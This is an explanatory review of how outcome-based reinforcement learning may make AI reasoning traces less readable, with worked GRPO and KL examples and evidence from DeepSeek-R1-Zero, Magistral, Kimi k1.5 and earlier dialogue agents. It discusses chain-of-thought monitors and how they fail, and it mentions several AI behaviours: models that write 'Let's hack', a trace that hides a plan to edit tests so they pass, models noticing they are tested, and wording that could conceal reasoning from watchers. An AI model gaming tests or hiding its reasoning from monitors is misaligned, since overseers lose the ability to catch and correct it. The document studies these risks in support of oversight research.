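# Readability and Language Drift of AI Reasoning Traces under Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning

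## Reasoning text, outcome rewards and what "readable" means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Asked for the area of an odd-shaped field, it may write several pages in which it splits the field into triangles, makes a mistake and tries again, before giving a one-line answer. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Much of it looks like ordinary prose, but a trace can also jump between English and Chinese, shrink to a string of notes, or contain phrases that no reader can make sense of.

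Many researchers suspect that training makes the reasoning text of AI models harder to read. Developers commonly reward these models only for the final answer, which does nothing to keep their reasoning readable. The concern is language drift, a gradual movement of a model's wording away from ordinary human language during training. Researchers disagree about how far this happens and whether more training makes it worse, partly because they mean different things by "readable".

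### Tokens, rewards and one training step

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a single Chinese character. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software running it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. Because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input, it can use its reasoning trace to store intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, describes the trace as working memory and argues that models of the usual design need it to carry out a long enough chain of steps.

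Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model and is the main reason that traces resemble human prose. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to imitate examples that someone else supplies.

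The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. In each training step, it attempted 32 questions from mathematics, coding and logic 16 times each. The model's tokens are picked partly by chance, so the attempts differ and some go wrong. The instructions told the model to put its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For a mathematics problem, a checker compared the answer with the known solution, and for a coding problem, it ran the program against test cases. A right answer and correct use of the markers earned equal rewards, and nothing else affected the reward.

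The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), next compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The reward for markers cancels out if all 16 attempts use them. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It caps how much one step counts and applies a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change without tying the model to any fixed way of writing. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are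 wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

The +1.7 applies to every token in the attempt, whether or not that token helped. If one of the four correct attempts is a tidy English derivation and another is half English and half Chinese, with a wrong turn in the middle, both get the same +1.7.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In process supervision, a person or another model grades the reasoning steps, for example on validity, brevity or style, and the grade enters the reward. This can keep a trace tidy, but Korbak and colleagues warn that it may also make the trace a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that the prominent published training recipes, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5, reward mainly outcomes. Companies that don't publish their recipes may do something else.

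DeepSeek used more than outcome rewards to train its released model, DeepSeek-R1. Before the main reinforcement learning, it trained the model on cold-start data, which consisted of thousands of readable worked solutions. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. It later made smaller versions by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer may also impose a length penalty, which reduces the reward as the number of tokens in the trace grows. Feedback aimed only at the answer can still change the trace, an effect called feedback spillover, because the same weights produce both.

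### Readable, faithful, monitorable

Readability, called legibility in many papers, is how well a person or another model can follow a trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rated it from 0 to 4. A trace gets 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the prompt, and 4 if the user who asked the question could easily follow all of it. The score doesn't depend on correctness, so a trace that tries three wrong approaches can still get a 4.

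Whether a trace is readable depends largely on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work defined legibility inconsistently and often relied on human annotators or strong AI judges. A trace may be coherent line by line but skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. A strong judge would call such a trace readable, but a weaker model or an ordinary user would be unable to follow it.

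Readability is different from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and mentions that a professor favours option B. The model writes a clear paragraph about bond energies and picks B, but without the remark about the professor, it picks C. The trace is readable but unfaithful, because it leaves out the remark that decided the answer.

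A trace can also be unreadable but faithful. For example, a model working on a seating puzzle might write "tarn tarn 4, over-blue, 2 stays tarn" and then seat every guest correctly. If the model fails when an experimenter deletes that line, the line most likely carries something the model uses, though no reader can tell what. Researchers have to infer faithfulness from behaviour in this way because nobody can read a model's reasoning directly from its internals. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a second model the first model's trace and answer for one question and has it predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. The more the trace improves the prediction, the more faithful it is considered.

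A trace can also be readable but too brief to reveal anything. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write "I'll fix this and rerun the tests", then edit the tests so that they pass. The sentence is plain English but gives no hint that the model will edit the tests. Emmons and colleagues score this separately as coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the same output. A trace in code or a foreign language can have full coverage without being readable.

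Monitorability is the property that ultimately matters for catching misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues define it in *Monitoring Monitorability* as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a chosen property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on both the trace and the reader. Their example is a faithful output in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Monitorability doesn't require faithfulness, since a trace that records the computation badly may still reveal a plan to cheat. Their score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25.

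A monitor can see a model's whole argument in plain words and still misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a reasoning model analyse code for security holes and asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. In one case the model wrongly claimed that stray null characters would make a program overflow its memory. The functions involved all stop at the same null character, but the jury unanimously accepted the analysis. Over 59 test cases, the jury's grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. The sample is small and the judgement is hard even for people, so the result is weak evidence about monitors in general.

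### Who reads the traces

Users read reasoning traces to check an answer or to find where the model misunderstood the question. Often they see only a summary, because some providers do not show the raw trace. Li and colleagues caution that a summary can drop hedges and backtracking and can look more coherent than the original. Odd wording in the traces annoys the users who see it. Sullivan and Koller (2026) report in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that people share workarounds online, such as instructions that restrict a model to a simplified form of technical English. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the kind of training in the DeepSeek example.) Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing raw traces to everyone, because companies might then feel pressure to train the traces to look safe.

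Developers read traces to learn what a model is doing and to find faults in their own tests. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and a trace can also show that a model has memorised the answer to a test question or noticed that it is being tested. Traces matter more now that companies use them in formal safety arguments. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to train or release, and says that the company has so far relied partly on traces for monitorability.

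Automated monitors do most of the reading at scale. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, say that language models now commonly do this job, reading another model's actions, its trace, or both. A monitor can flag a suspicious step so that the surrounding system blocks it or passes it to a person. Emmons and colleagues treat readability to humans as a lower bound on what monitors in general can use, because an AI monitor may be able to follow text that a person cannot.

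### Four forms of unreadable text

Language mixing is the use of more than one human language in a trace, or of a language other than the question's. In an invented example, a trace reads "So the total is 48, 但是 the deposit comes off first", where the Chinese means "but". DeepSeek saw language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Clipped text drops articles, verbs and connecting words, as in "n even fails, check odd, 3 ok, 5 ok, pattern holds, done". A mathematician could probably rebuild the argument but a schoolchild could not, and neither could tell from the text whether the model checked 7.

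Models also repurpose ordinary words, using them often and in a sense that readers can't work out from normal usage. A hypothetical example is a trace full of phrases like "ledger the input, then ledger the gate", where "ledger" might mean record, check or ignore. Sullivan and Koller give a mild real example in the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. In a more misleading case, a small Llama model that they trained on school arithmetic with outcome rewards referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog in one of its traces.

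Some passages consist of repeated or meaningless tokens. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, the trace included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", among stray quotation marks, shortly before the model moved on to its final code.

A single readability score combines language mixing, clipped text and endless repetition, though these may well have different causes. On the scale of Emmons and colleagues, a flawless Chinese argument in reply to an English question gets the same 0 as gibberish. DeepSeek attributes the mixing in its model to a base model that had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing always counts as drift, since bilingual people switch languages too. Length penalties are an obvious possible cause of clipped text. Endless repetition of one token can come from a model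 exploiting a flawed reward, so Sullivan and Koller exclude such cases from their study of drift.

The type of drift also determines which readers are affected. A switch into Chinese makes the text unreadable to a user who reads only English but may barely affect a multilingual monitor. Meaningless tokens are unreadable to everyone, but they are easy to notice. Repurposed words are probably the worst for oversight, because the sentence looks normal and a human or machine reader may assume the ordinary meaning. Remedies are also specific to the type of drift. A language-consistency reward that counts English words would miss repurposed words, giving full marks to "ledger the input, then ledger the gate".

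## Why rewarding only answers could change the language of the reasoning

In DeepSeek's training step, a half-Chinese attempt with a wrong turn in it earned the same +1.7 as a tidy English one. The reason lies in the policy gradient, the rule on which GRPO and its relatives build. After each attempt, the algorithm changes the model's weights θ in proportion to

(R − m) × Σₜ ∇θ log pθ(xₜ | q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

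R is the attempt's reward, m the average reward, q the question and xₜ the token at position t. pθ(xₜ | …) is the probability the model gave that token, and ∇θ log pθ is the direction to move the weights to make it more likely. Because (R − m) multiplies the sum over all tokens in the attempt, an above-average reward pushes up the probability of every token, whether or not it helped. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of this method to train agents that bargained in English, with a discount that gave later words more of the credit.

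A useless token doesn't necessarily become more common over a long run. Suppose a model opens a line with "hmm" half the time and "well" the other half, and the choice makes no difference. Over many attempts, the two words appear equally often with right and wrong answers, so the pushes cancel. In a single group of 16, they rarely cancel exactly. If "hmm" appears in 3 of the 4 right attempts and 5 of the 12 wrong ones, its advantages add up to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and those of "well" add up to about −2.3. The next group may push the other way, but the reward doesn't bring the odds back to even. By contrast, a word that tends to appear alongside good reasoning gets repeated pushes in the same direction. So does a word that improves the reasoning, and the calculation treats both the same way.

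Sullivan and Koller prove a formal version of the argument. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what people would write and what the model writes. The divergence is zero if the two match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write falls towards zero. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, reward can keep rising while drift goes to infinity, because the model can replace its traces with any strings that still lead to the same answers. Supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on drift because its examples are fixed, and the model scores worse as it makes them less likely. The proof is about what can happen, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run.

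### Proposed causes

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists six possible causes of the odd text and sorts them by whether the text is useful and whether it amounts to thinking. Most discussion assumes that it is both. 1a3orn thinks the other combinations deserve more attention, and readers of the post suggested more possible causes.

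The language of the reasoning could drift by chance, without any benefit to the model. 1a3orn compares this to the speech of people cut off on an island for four centuries, which would change without suiting the island any better. If chance were the only cause, developers could require plain language without losing accuracy. 1a3orn doubts this, because developers who tried it reported some loss. Chance drift should also take separate training runs in different directions. Sullivan and Koller trained the same small Llama model five times with outcome rewards and had each version guess the others' answers from their traces. These versions guessed less accurately than five versions trained by imitation, and the result was the same with a small Gemma model. This fits chance drift, but the results would look the same if each run had found a different useful shorthand.

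A length penalty directly favours clipped text, because articles and connecting words use tokens and seldom change the answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues list the cost of tokens among the incentives that could lead developers to shorten traces. A hard limit on length can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty, since an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, another forum post, speculates that this happened to an OpenAI coding model whose traces had lost words such as "the" and "is". If pressure on length causes clipping, a larger penalty should produce more of it, and the clipped text should use fewer tokens. A common word is often a single token, so an abbreviation can use more tokens than the word it replaces. A trace full of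 such abbreviations looks more like an imitation of human notes than a way to save tokens.

Unusual wording may also make the reasoning better. 1a3orn describes how this could begin when an ordinary word takes on a slightly special sense, as when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote "watchers" for people who might be reading its trace. More words could follow, or a mixture of two languages could become a stable blend. If the new wording helps the model reason, removing it should greatly reduce accuracy. 1a3orn also expects that word frequencies would then follow the pattern found in human languages, where a few words are very common and frequency drops steeply for the rest. But 1a3orn points out that English already has fine distinctions, such as that between a "reasonable" plan and a "robust" one, so a model has little need for a private code.

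Sullivan and Koller's theory seems to support the idea that drift brings real gains, because they also prove that loosening a cap on drift always raises the maximum reward. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the traces. Suppose people fail a hard problem nine times in ten. A model that solves it every time has moved far from what people write, even if each trace is a clear English proof. Sullivan and Koller argue that if only the answers changed, wrong arguments would come before right answers, so the words must have changed their meaning. That argument does not apply to the clear proof, which is rare among human attempts but easy to read. They have not yet tested the theorem by experiment, and they leave open how much a given cap would reduce the reward.

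Some of the odd text in reasoning traces may be a useless habit. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning and the answer is rewarded, the update reinforces both, and the repetition becomes more likely the next time the model reasons that way. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and wears them ever after, and calls such habits "spandrels", a biologist's term for by-products that serve no purpose. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares them to vestigial organs. Removing them should reduce accuracy little, if at all.

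The evidence for the vestigial account comes from a model that approved or rejected loan applications and earned reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. The researcher Andy Arditi then forced it to answer at once, with no trace, and it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. The post attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, but the trace may also have helped the model follow the rule. In a variation where the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income, a model that mentioned income usually drew the sensible conclusion and lost the reward. Reasoning that ignored income became more common because it was correlated with reward, even though income was the deciding fact. All these traces were in ordinary English,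 so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it produces strange wording.

A commenter on the post guessed that a length penalty would remove most vestigial text. The post's author agreed that it probably would, but advised against one because the penalty might teach a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

Meaningless tokens could also help by giving the model more computation. The model runs its whole network once for each token it produces, and later steps can use the internal results of earlier ones. Several commenters on 1a3orn's post raise this possibility for repeated words. One of them looked at the blocks of dots in METR's sample of GPT-5's reasoning and found that nearly every block had exactly 16, so the number of dots probably carried no information. If this account is right, deleting the filler should hurt performance, but replacing it with other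 filler of the same length should not.

The other three causes on 1a3orn's list are more specific:

- Filler may push a stale line of reasoning further back in the text, so that a new approach has room to start. The odd text should then come in large blocks, and should be rarer in models that can use tools, which offer other ways to break a rut.
- A model may write strangely to hide its reasoning from people. 1a3orn sees no way for this to arise unless developers train on what the traces say. In o3's traces, the word "marinade" was about 8,300 times as common as in ordinary text on science puzzles and about 6,900 times as common on tests of alignment, where concealment would matter more.
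- Two learned routines may interfere, much as a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard. This should happen on unusual combinations of tasks, and it should not grow much as training goes on.

### What holds the wording in place

Reinforcement learning can only reward text that a model already produces at least occasionally. After pretraining, almost everything a model writes resembles human text, so a wholly new language would never appear and be rewarded. Baker and colleagues add that the most useful traces are probably in human language too. A model that writes "let me try to skip some of the unit tests" becomes more likely to skip them, because actions in human text tend to follow stated plans. If clear reasoning leads to right answers, outcome rewards will reinforce it.

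How firmly these habits hold may depend on whether the starting model can already do the task. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school arithmetic, five times with outcome rewards and five times by imitation. They then cut each trace off at ten points and asked three other small models to guess its final answer from the partial trace, without the question. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, counting the first answer it gave before it went on to make up new questions. It reached 79%, largely by learning to stop, and its reward-trained traces were as easy to follow as its imitation-trained ones. Llama and Gemma started at about 8% and 3% and reached 23% and 12%. Their reward-trained traces were harder to follow than their imitation-trained ones, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. Only Qwen already knew the task, so something else about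 it could explain the difference. The drift was also much milder than in the strangest passages from frontier models.

Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a small example shows how much depends on its size. Suppose a model has two ways to write out a solution. It uses plain trace A with probability 0.6 and is right 70% of the time, and it uses odd trace B with probability 0.4 and is right 75% of the time. The training objective is the average reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best trade-off multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/b) and rescales, which gives

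odds of B = (0.4/0.6) × exp(0.05/b)

At b = 0.1 the odds of B are about 1.1, so B rises from 40% to 52%. At b = 0.01 the odds are about 99, so B rises to about 99%.

Suppose both traces are right 70% of the time. Without a length penalty, B's share stays at 40% for any b. But if A takes 400 tokens, B takes 200, and every 100 tokens reduces the reward by 0.01, B's average reward is 0.02 higher than A's. This 0.02 replaces the 0.05 in the formula. The table shows B's final share in these cases and two others.

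| Case | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| B is right 5 points more often | 52% | 99% |
| Equal accuracy, no length cost | 40% | 40% |
| Equal accuracy, B saves 0.02 in length cost | 45% | 83% |
| B is right 1 point less often but saves 0.02 in length cost | 42% | 64% |
| B is right 5 points more often but starts at 1% | 2% | 60% |

With a weak penalty, a small advantage is enough to make the odd trace dominant, and a deduction for length can outweigh a small loss of accuracy. In the last row, readable cold-start examples make plain writing nearly universal before reinforcement learning begins. The odd trace then starts out much rarer, but it still becomes dominant if the penalty is weak enough.

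The penalty also limits drift less if developers keep updating the starting point, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. In the first case at b = 0.1, each update lets the odds of B grow by another factor of exp(0.5), if training settles in between. After ten rounds, B has a probability of 99%, the same as after a single round at b = 0.01.

A strong penalty can also cause odd behavior. A commenter on 1a3orn's post describes a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after touching down, because the penalty keeps it close to its starting policy, which acted at random. A language model might similarly keep some human-sounding phrases that no longer serve a purpose.

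If developers also reward final answers for clear prose, feedback spillover may make the trace clearer too. But spillover can make the trace less clear if the feedback teaches the model to leave things out of its answers.

### Dialogue agents that left English

Several years before reasoning models existed, researchers saw a model's English get worse when it was rewarded for success. Lewis and colleagues trained agents on 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided up books, hats and balls, then had the agents bargain with each other for points. When both agents learned from the reward, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one agent and gave the other a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. The learning agent's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, still rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues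 note that this may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one model to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German, with a reward that depended only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The English also lost many of its small grammatical words. For a sentence about a man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times. The second model still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at a table. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35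 cases where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

A message can be perfect English and still have a private meaning. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) shows this with a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The paper distinguishes structural drift, which affects grammar, from semantic drift, in which words no longer fit the picture, and pragmatic drift, in which the listener takes a message differently from a human reader. To isolate pragmatic drift, an experiment let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written. In one case it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess which was meant, but the listener that had trained alongside the speaker picked the right one.

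Researchers in this period tried to preserve the language without losing the gains from reward training. Lazaridou and colleagues added a KL penalty to a speaker that had learned from human captions. Without the penalty, the speaker wrote strings such as "it is camping camping" and human listeners chose correctly 62% of the time. The penalty raised this to 69%, still below the 78% for the captioning model before any reward training. Freezing the captioning model worked better. The model proposed 20 captions, the reward trained only a separate component that chose among them, and human listeners chose correctly 86% of the time in the best version.

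Lee and colleagues instead added a reward for messages that were likely under an English language model. The English score recovered to 21.63, and a further reward for messages that matched the picture each sentence described raised it to 23.65. The German score also rose, to 27.87, so in this case constraining the language improved task performance.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same relay. They repeatedly copied the model, trained the copy on the reward for a while, and had the original imitate the copy's output for a limited number of steps. Brief imitation tends to pass on regular patterns and lose erratic ones. Ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.32 points but lowered the English score by 10.2, while their method raised the German score by 12.6 with no loss of English. When they switched back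 to ordinary reward training partway through, the English score fell sharply. Mixing heavily weighted supervised examples into the reward training also stopped the drift, but left the German score 3.6 points below that of their method.

These agents were small networks with little pretraining, so their habits from human text were far weaker than those of a modern language model. The writer and reader in each game were also separate models that had to adapt to each other. A reasoning model writes and reads its trace with the same weights, which may make private meanings easier to form.

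### Observations that would tell the causes apart

Several causes may operate in one model, and the cause of a particular habit may change over time. 1a3orn suggests that a verbal tic could begin as an accident, then help by breaking up repetition, and finally become a working shorthand.

| Proposed cause | What to look for in traces and training | Effect of changing the odd text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance drift | Separate runs drift in different directions | Training for plain wording costs no accuracy |
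| Length cost | Clipping grows with the penalty and saves tokens | Writing the notes out in full costs tokens but not accuracy |
| Better wording | Odd wording spreads as accuracy rises, even with no length cost | Removing it or forcing plain language lowers accuracy |
| Useless habit | Odd text sits beside successful reasoning | Removing it changes accuracy little or not at all |
| Extra computation | Filler has no stable meaning | Deleting it lowers accuracy, but other filler of equal length works as well |
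| Clearing a stale line of thought | Large blocks of filler come before a new approach | Removing them lowers the chance that one of several attempts succeeds |
| Concealment | Odd text increases where a model is likely to be under observation | A plain version reveals plans that the original hid |
| Conflicting routines | Odd text appears on unusual mixtures of tasks and does not grow much with training | Practice on those mixtures removes it |

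## What developers saw while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero and other open models

Only a model's developers can watch its reasoning text change over a whole training run, because they have the intermediate versions and every attempt the model made. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, which produced about 5.3 million attempts, is the best-documented large run in which the reward ignored the wording of the reasoning.

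### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The pretraining text was ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with a good deal of mathematics and code. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company says that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, which it had not included on purpose. So the pretraining data included many worked solutions, some of them by other AI models, although DeepSeek gave R1-Zero none to imitate afterwards.

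DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It put every question in the same short template, a conversation between a user and an assistant, with no example of good reasoning and no instructions about style or language. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the company kept the template this simple to observe how the model's reasoning developed by itself.

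Fixed rules computed the reward, because DeepSeek had seen models learn to exploit neural-network judges in long runs.

All the questions were in Chinese or English. The supplement lists about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options. On a four-option question that the model can't solve, about 4 of its 16 attempts will be right by luck, and rewarding them adds noise to the wording of the traces.

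The published list of training questions may not match this run exactly. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions and counted that as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions, more than twice the number on the list. DeepSeek also doesn't give the share of Chinese questions, which would matter for explaining the language mixing.

Little held the model close to its starting point, since the penalty for moving away from the reference copy had a coefficient of only 0.001. (The coefficient isn't directly comparable with b in the worked example earlier, because GRPO rescales the rewards.)

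During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Papers from 2025 often quote 71.0% instead of 77.9%, because that was the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper. Accuracy and the length of the model's attempts both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The training run took 198 hours on 512 chips.

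DeepSeek tracked one feature of the language during training. Three people chose ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the company counted them at each stage. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. The traces were also growing longer, which may explain part of the increase. In the sample DeepSeek published from an intermediate version, the model interrupts an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", which is odd but easy to understand.

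### What DeepSeek reported about readability

DeepSeek briefly reports that R1-Zero suffered from "poor readability and language mixing, occasionally combining English and Chinese" within one trace. The main text attributes the mixing to the base model's languages, but the supplement says only that they "might be the cause".

An earlier version was blunter about readability. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps of the project, quotes DeepSeek's remark that R1-Zero's content "is often not suitable for reading". If DeepSeek chose its words carefully, the text was often hard to read but only occasionally mixed languages, so mixing can't have been the only cause.

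The supplement contains some hints about what "poor readability" meant. To make cold-start data for the next model, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of questions and kept those with a right answer and a readable format. Its filters checked for repetition as well as mixed languages. R1-Zero also gave only the final answer after its reasoning, so a user who wanted an explanation had to read the raw reasoning. Some of the poor readability may therefore have come from how the output was presented.

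These filters must have produced a count of rejected traces, which would have been a direct estimate of how often the text went wrong. DeepSeek did not publish that count, a readability score for R1-Zero, the step at which mixing began, or whether mixed traces were right more or less often than others. It also did not report how often the base model mixed languages under the same template before reinforcement learning, and without that number nobody can tell how much of the mixing the training added. R1-Zero's final weights are public, so outsiders can count mixed traces from the finished model but not from earlier in training. Later papers, including *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), have measured mixing in other released models.

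Later papers repeat DeepSeek's remark without adding to it, so the claims in them probably all come from the same observation. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a long study of DeepSeek-R1 by outside researchers, mentions R1-Zero's "poor readability" and "language switching" as background to the newer model.

DeepSeek's description of output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" refers to an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, after the first stage of reinforcement learning, not to R1-Zero. That version had started from readable cold-start data and trained with a language-consistency reward, but DeepSeek still had to filter out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. In the next stage, the company again saw frequent language mixing, especially when the training questions came in several languages. Starting from readable examples evidently wasn't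 enough to keep the traces readable, though DeepSeek gives no figures here either.

DeepSeek's most informative evidence about language mixing comes from a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company had already taught to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on this model with and without the language-consistency reward. The share of words in the intended language fell gradually over about 5,000 steps without the reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward slightly reduced coding performance. The chart's scale runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so most words seem to have stayed in the intended language throughout. A stray Chinese word in every trace could produce the same average as a few traces entirely in Chinese.

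This comparison changed one thing and tracked the result over time, whereas none of DeepSeek's remarks about R1-Zero describe such a test. Language mixing also increased even though DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the distillation data.

### QwQ, Magistral, Kimi k1.5 and smaller runs

Alibaba's Qwen team reported similar faults in an early reasoning model, *QwQ-32B-Preview*. In the model card, the team warned that the model "may mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly" and may reason in circles without reaching a conclusion. Another wording of the card has the model "may occasionally mix different languages", but the card gives no rate. It lists these faults as limitations of an experimental model and doesn't link them to any stage of training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused them.

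The French company Mistral AI came closer to repeating the R1-Zero experiment. For Magistral Medium, it applied reinforcement learning to Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions but had seen no reasoning traces from another reasoning model. AIME accuracy rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral went further than DeepSeek by removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, arguing that the model moves far away regardless and that keeping a reference copy wastes computing power.

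*Magistral* (2025) reports that in early experiments without any constraint on language, the outputs "frequently" mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral found these outputs coherent and objected only because users would dislike them, so the company's final training recipe rewards answers that keep to one language. Magistral Small had supervised training on Magistral Medium's traces before its own reinforcement learning, so it isn't a separate test of what happens without example traces.

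Mistral's mixed-language traces still made sense, while the "poor readability" in R1-Zero may have been a problem for every reader. Mistral's traces also included Russian, which makes it less likely that mixing is peculiar to models trained mainly on Chinese and English data. Mistral's mathematics and coding problems seem to have been in English before it translated a tenth of them for the final recipe. If so, the model used other languages even though the questions didn't call for them.

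Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI lightly fine-tuned Kimi k1.5 on a small set of long solutions that it had produced by prompting and then checked (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi k1.5*). These examples were meant to demonstrate planning, checking, reconsidering and trying alternatives. Kimi k1.5 is therefore a poor test of whether outcome rewards alone make reasoning less readable. The team also removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from the training set, along with any question the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. This should have reduced the lucky guesses that reinforce arbitrary text.

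Kimi's training is more relevant to clipped text. Reinforcement learning gave Kimi long, accurate and expensive answers, so the team added a second round that favoured short ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this cut average answer length by around 20% on AIME and 10% on an easier set of mathematics problems. A model could shorten its answers that much by dropping repeated checks, without changing its grammar.

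Training pushed R1-Zero and Magistral toward longer outputs. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily, and Mistral found that reward rose with the logarithm of output length. Mistral's length penalty applied only near the maximum length and never exceeded a tenth of a point. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral describe language mixing, loops and overlong paragraphs, which fit this pattern because a model under pressure to save words would not produce them.

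Smaller academic runs also had trouble with length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that reinforcement learning did not always lengthen traces steadily. It addressed this by combining a reward tied to length with a penalty for repetition, presumably because a model rewarded for length will pad its traces. Sullivan and Koller trained small models from base models, a starting point closer to R1-Zero's, and the traces became harder to follow in two of three cases.

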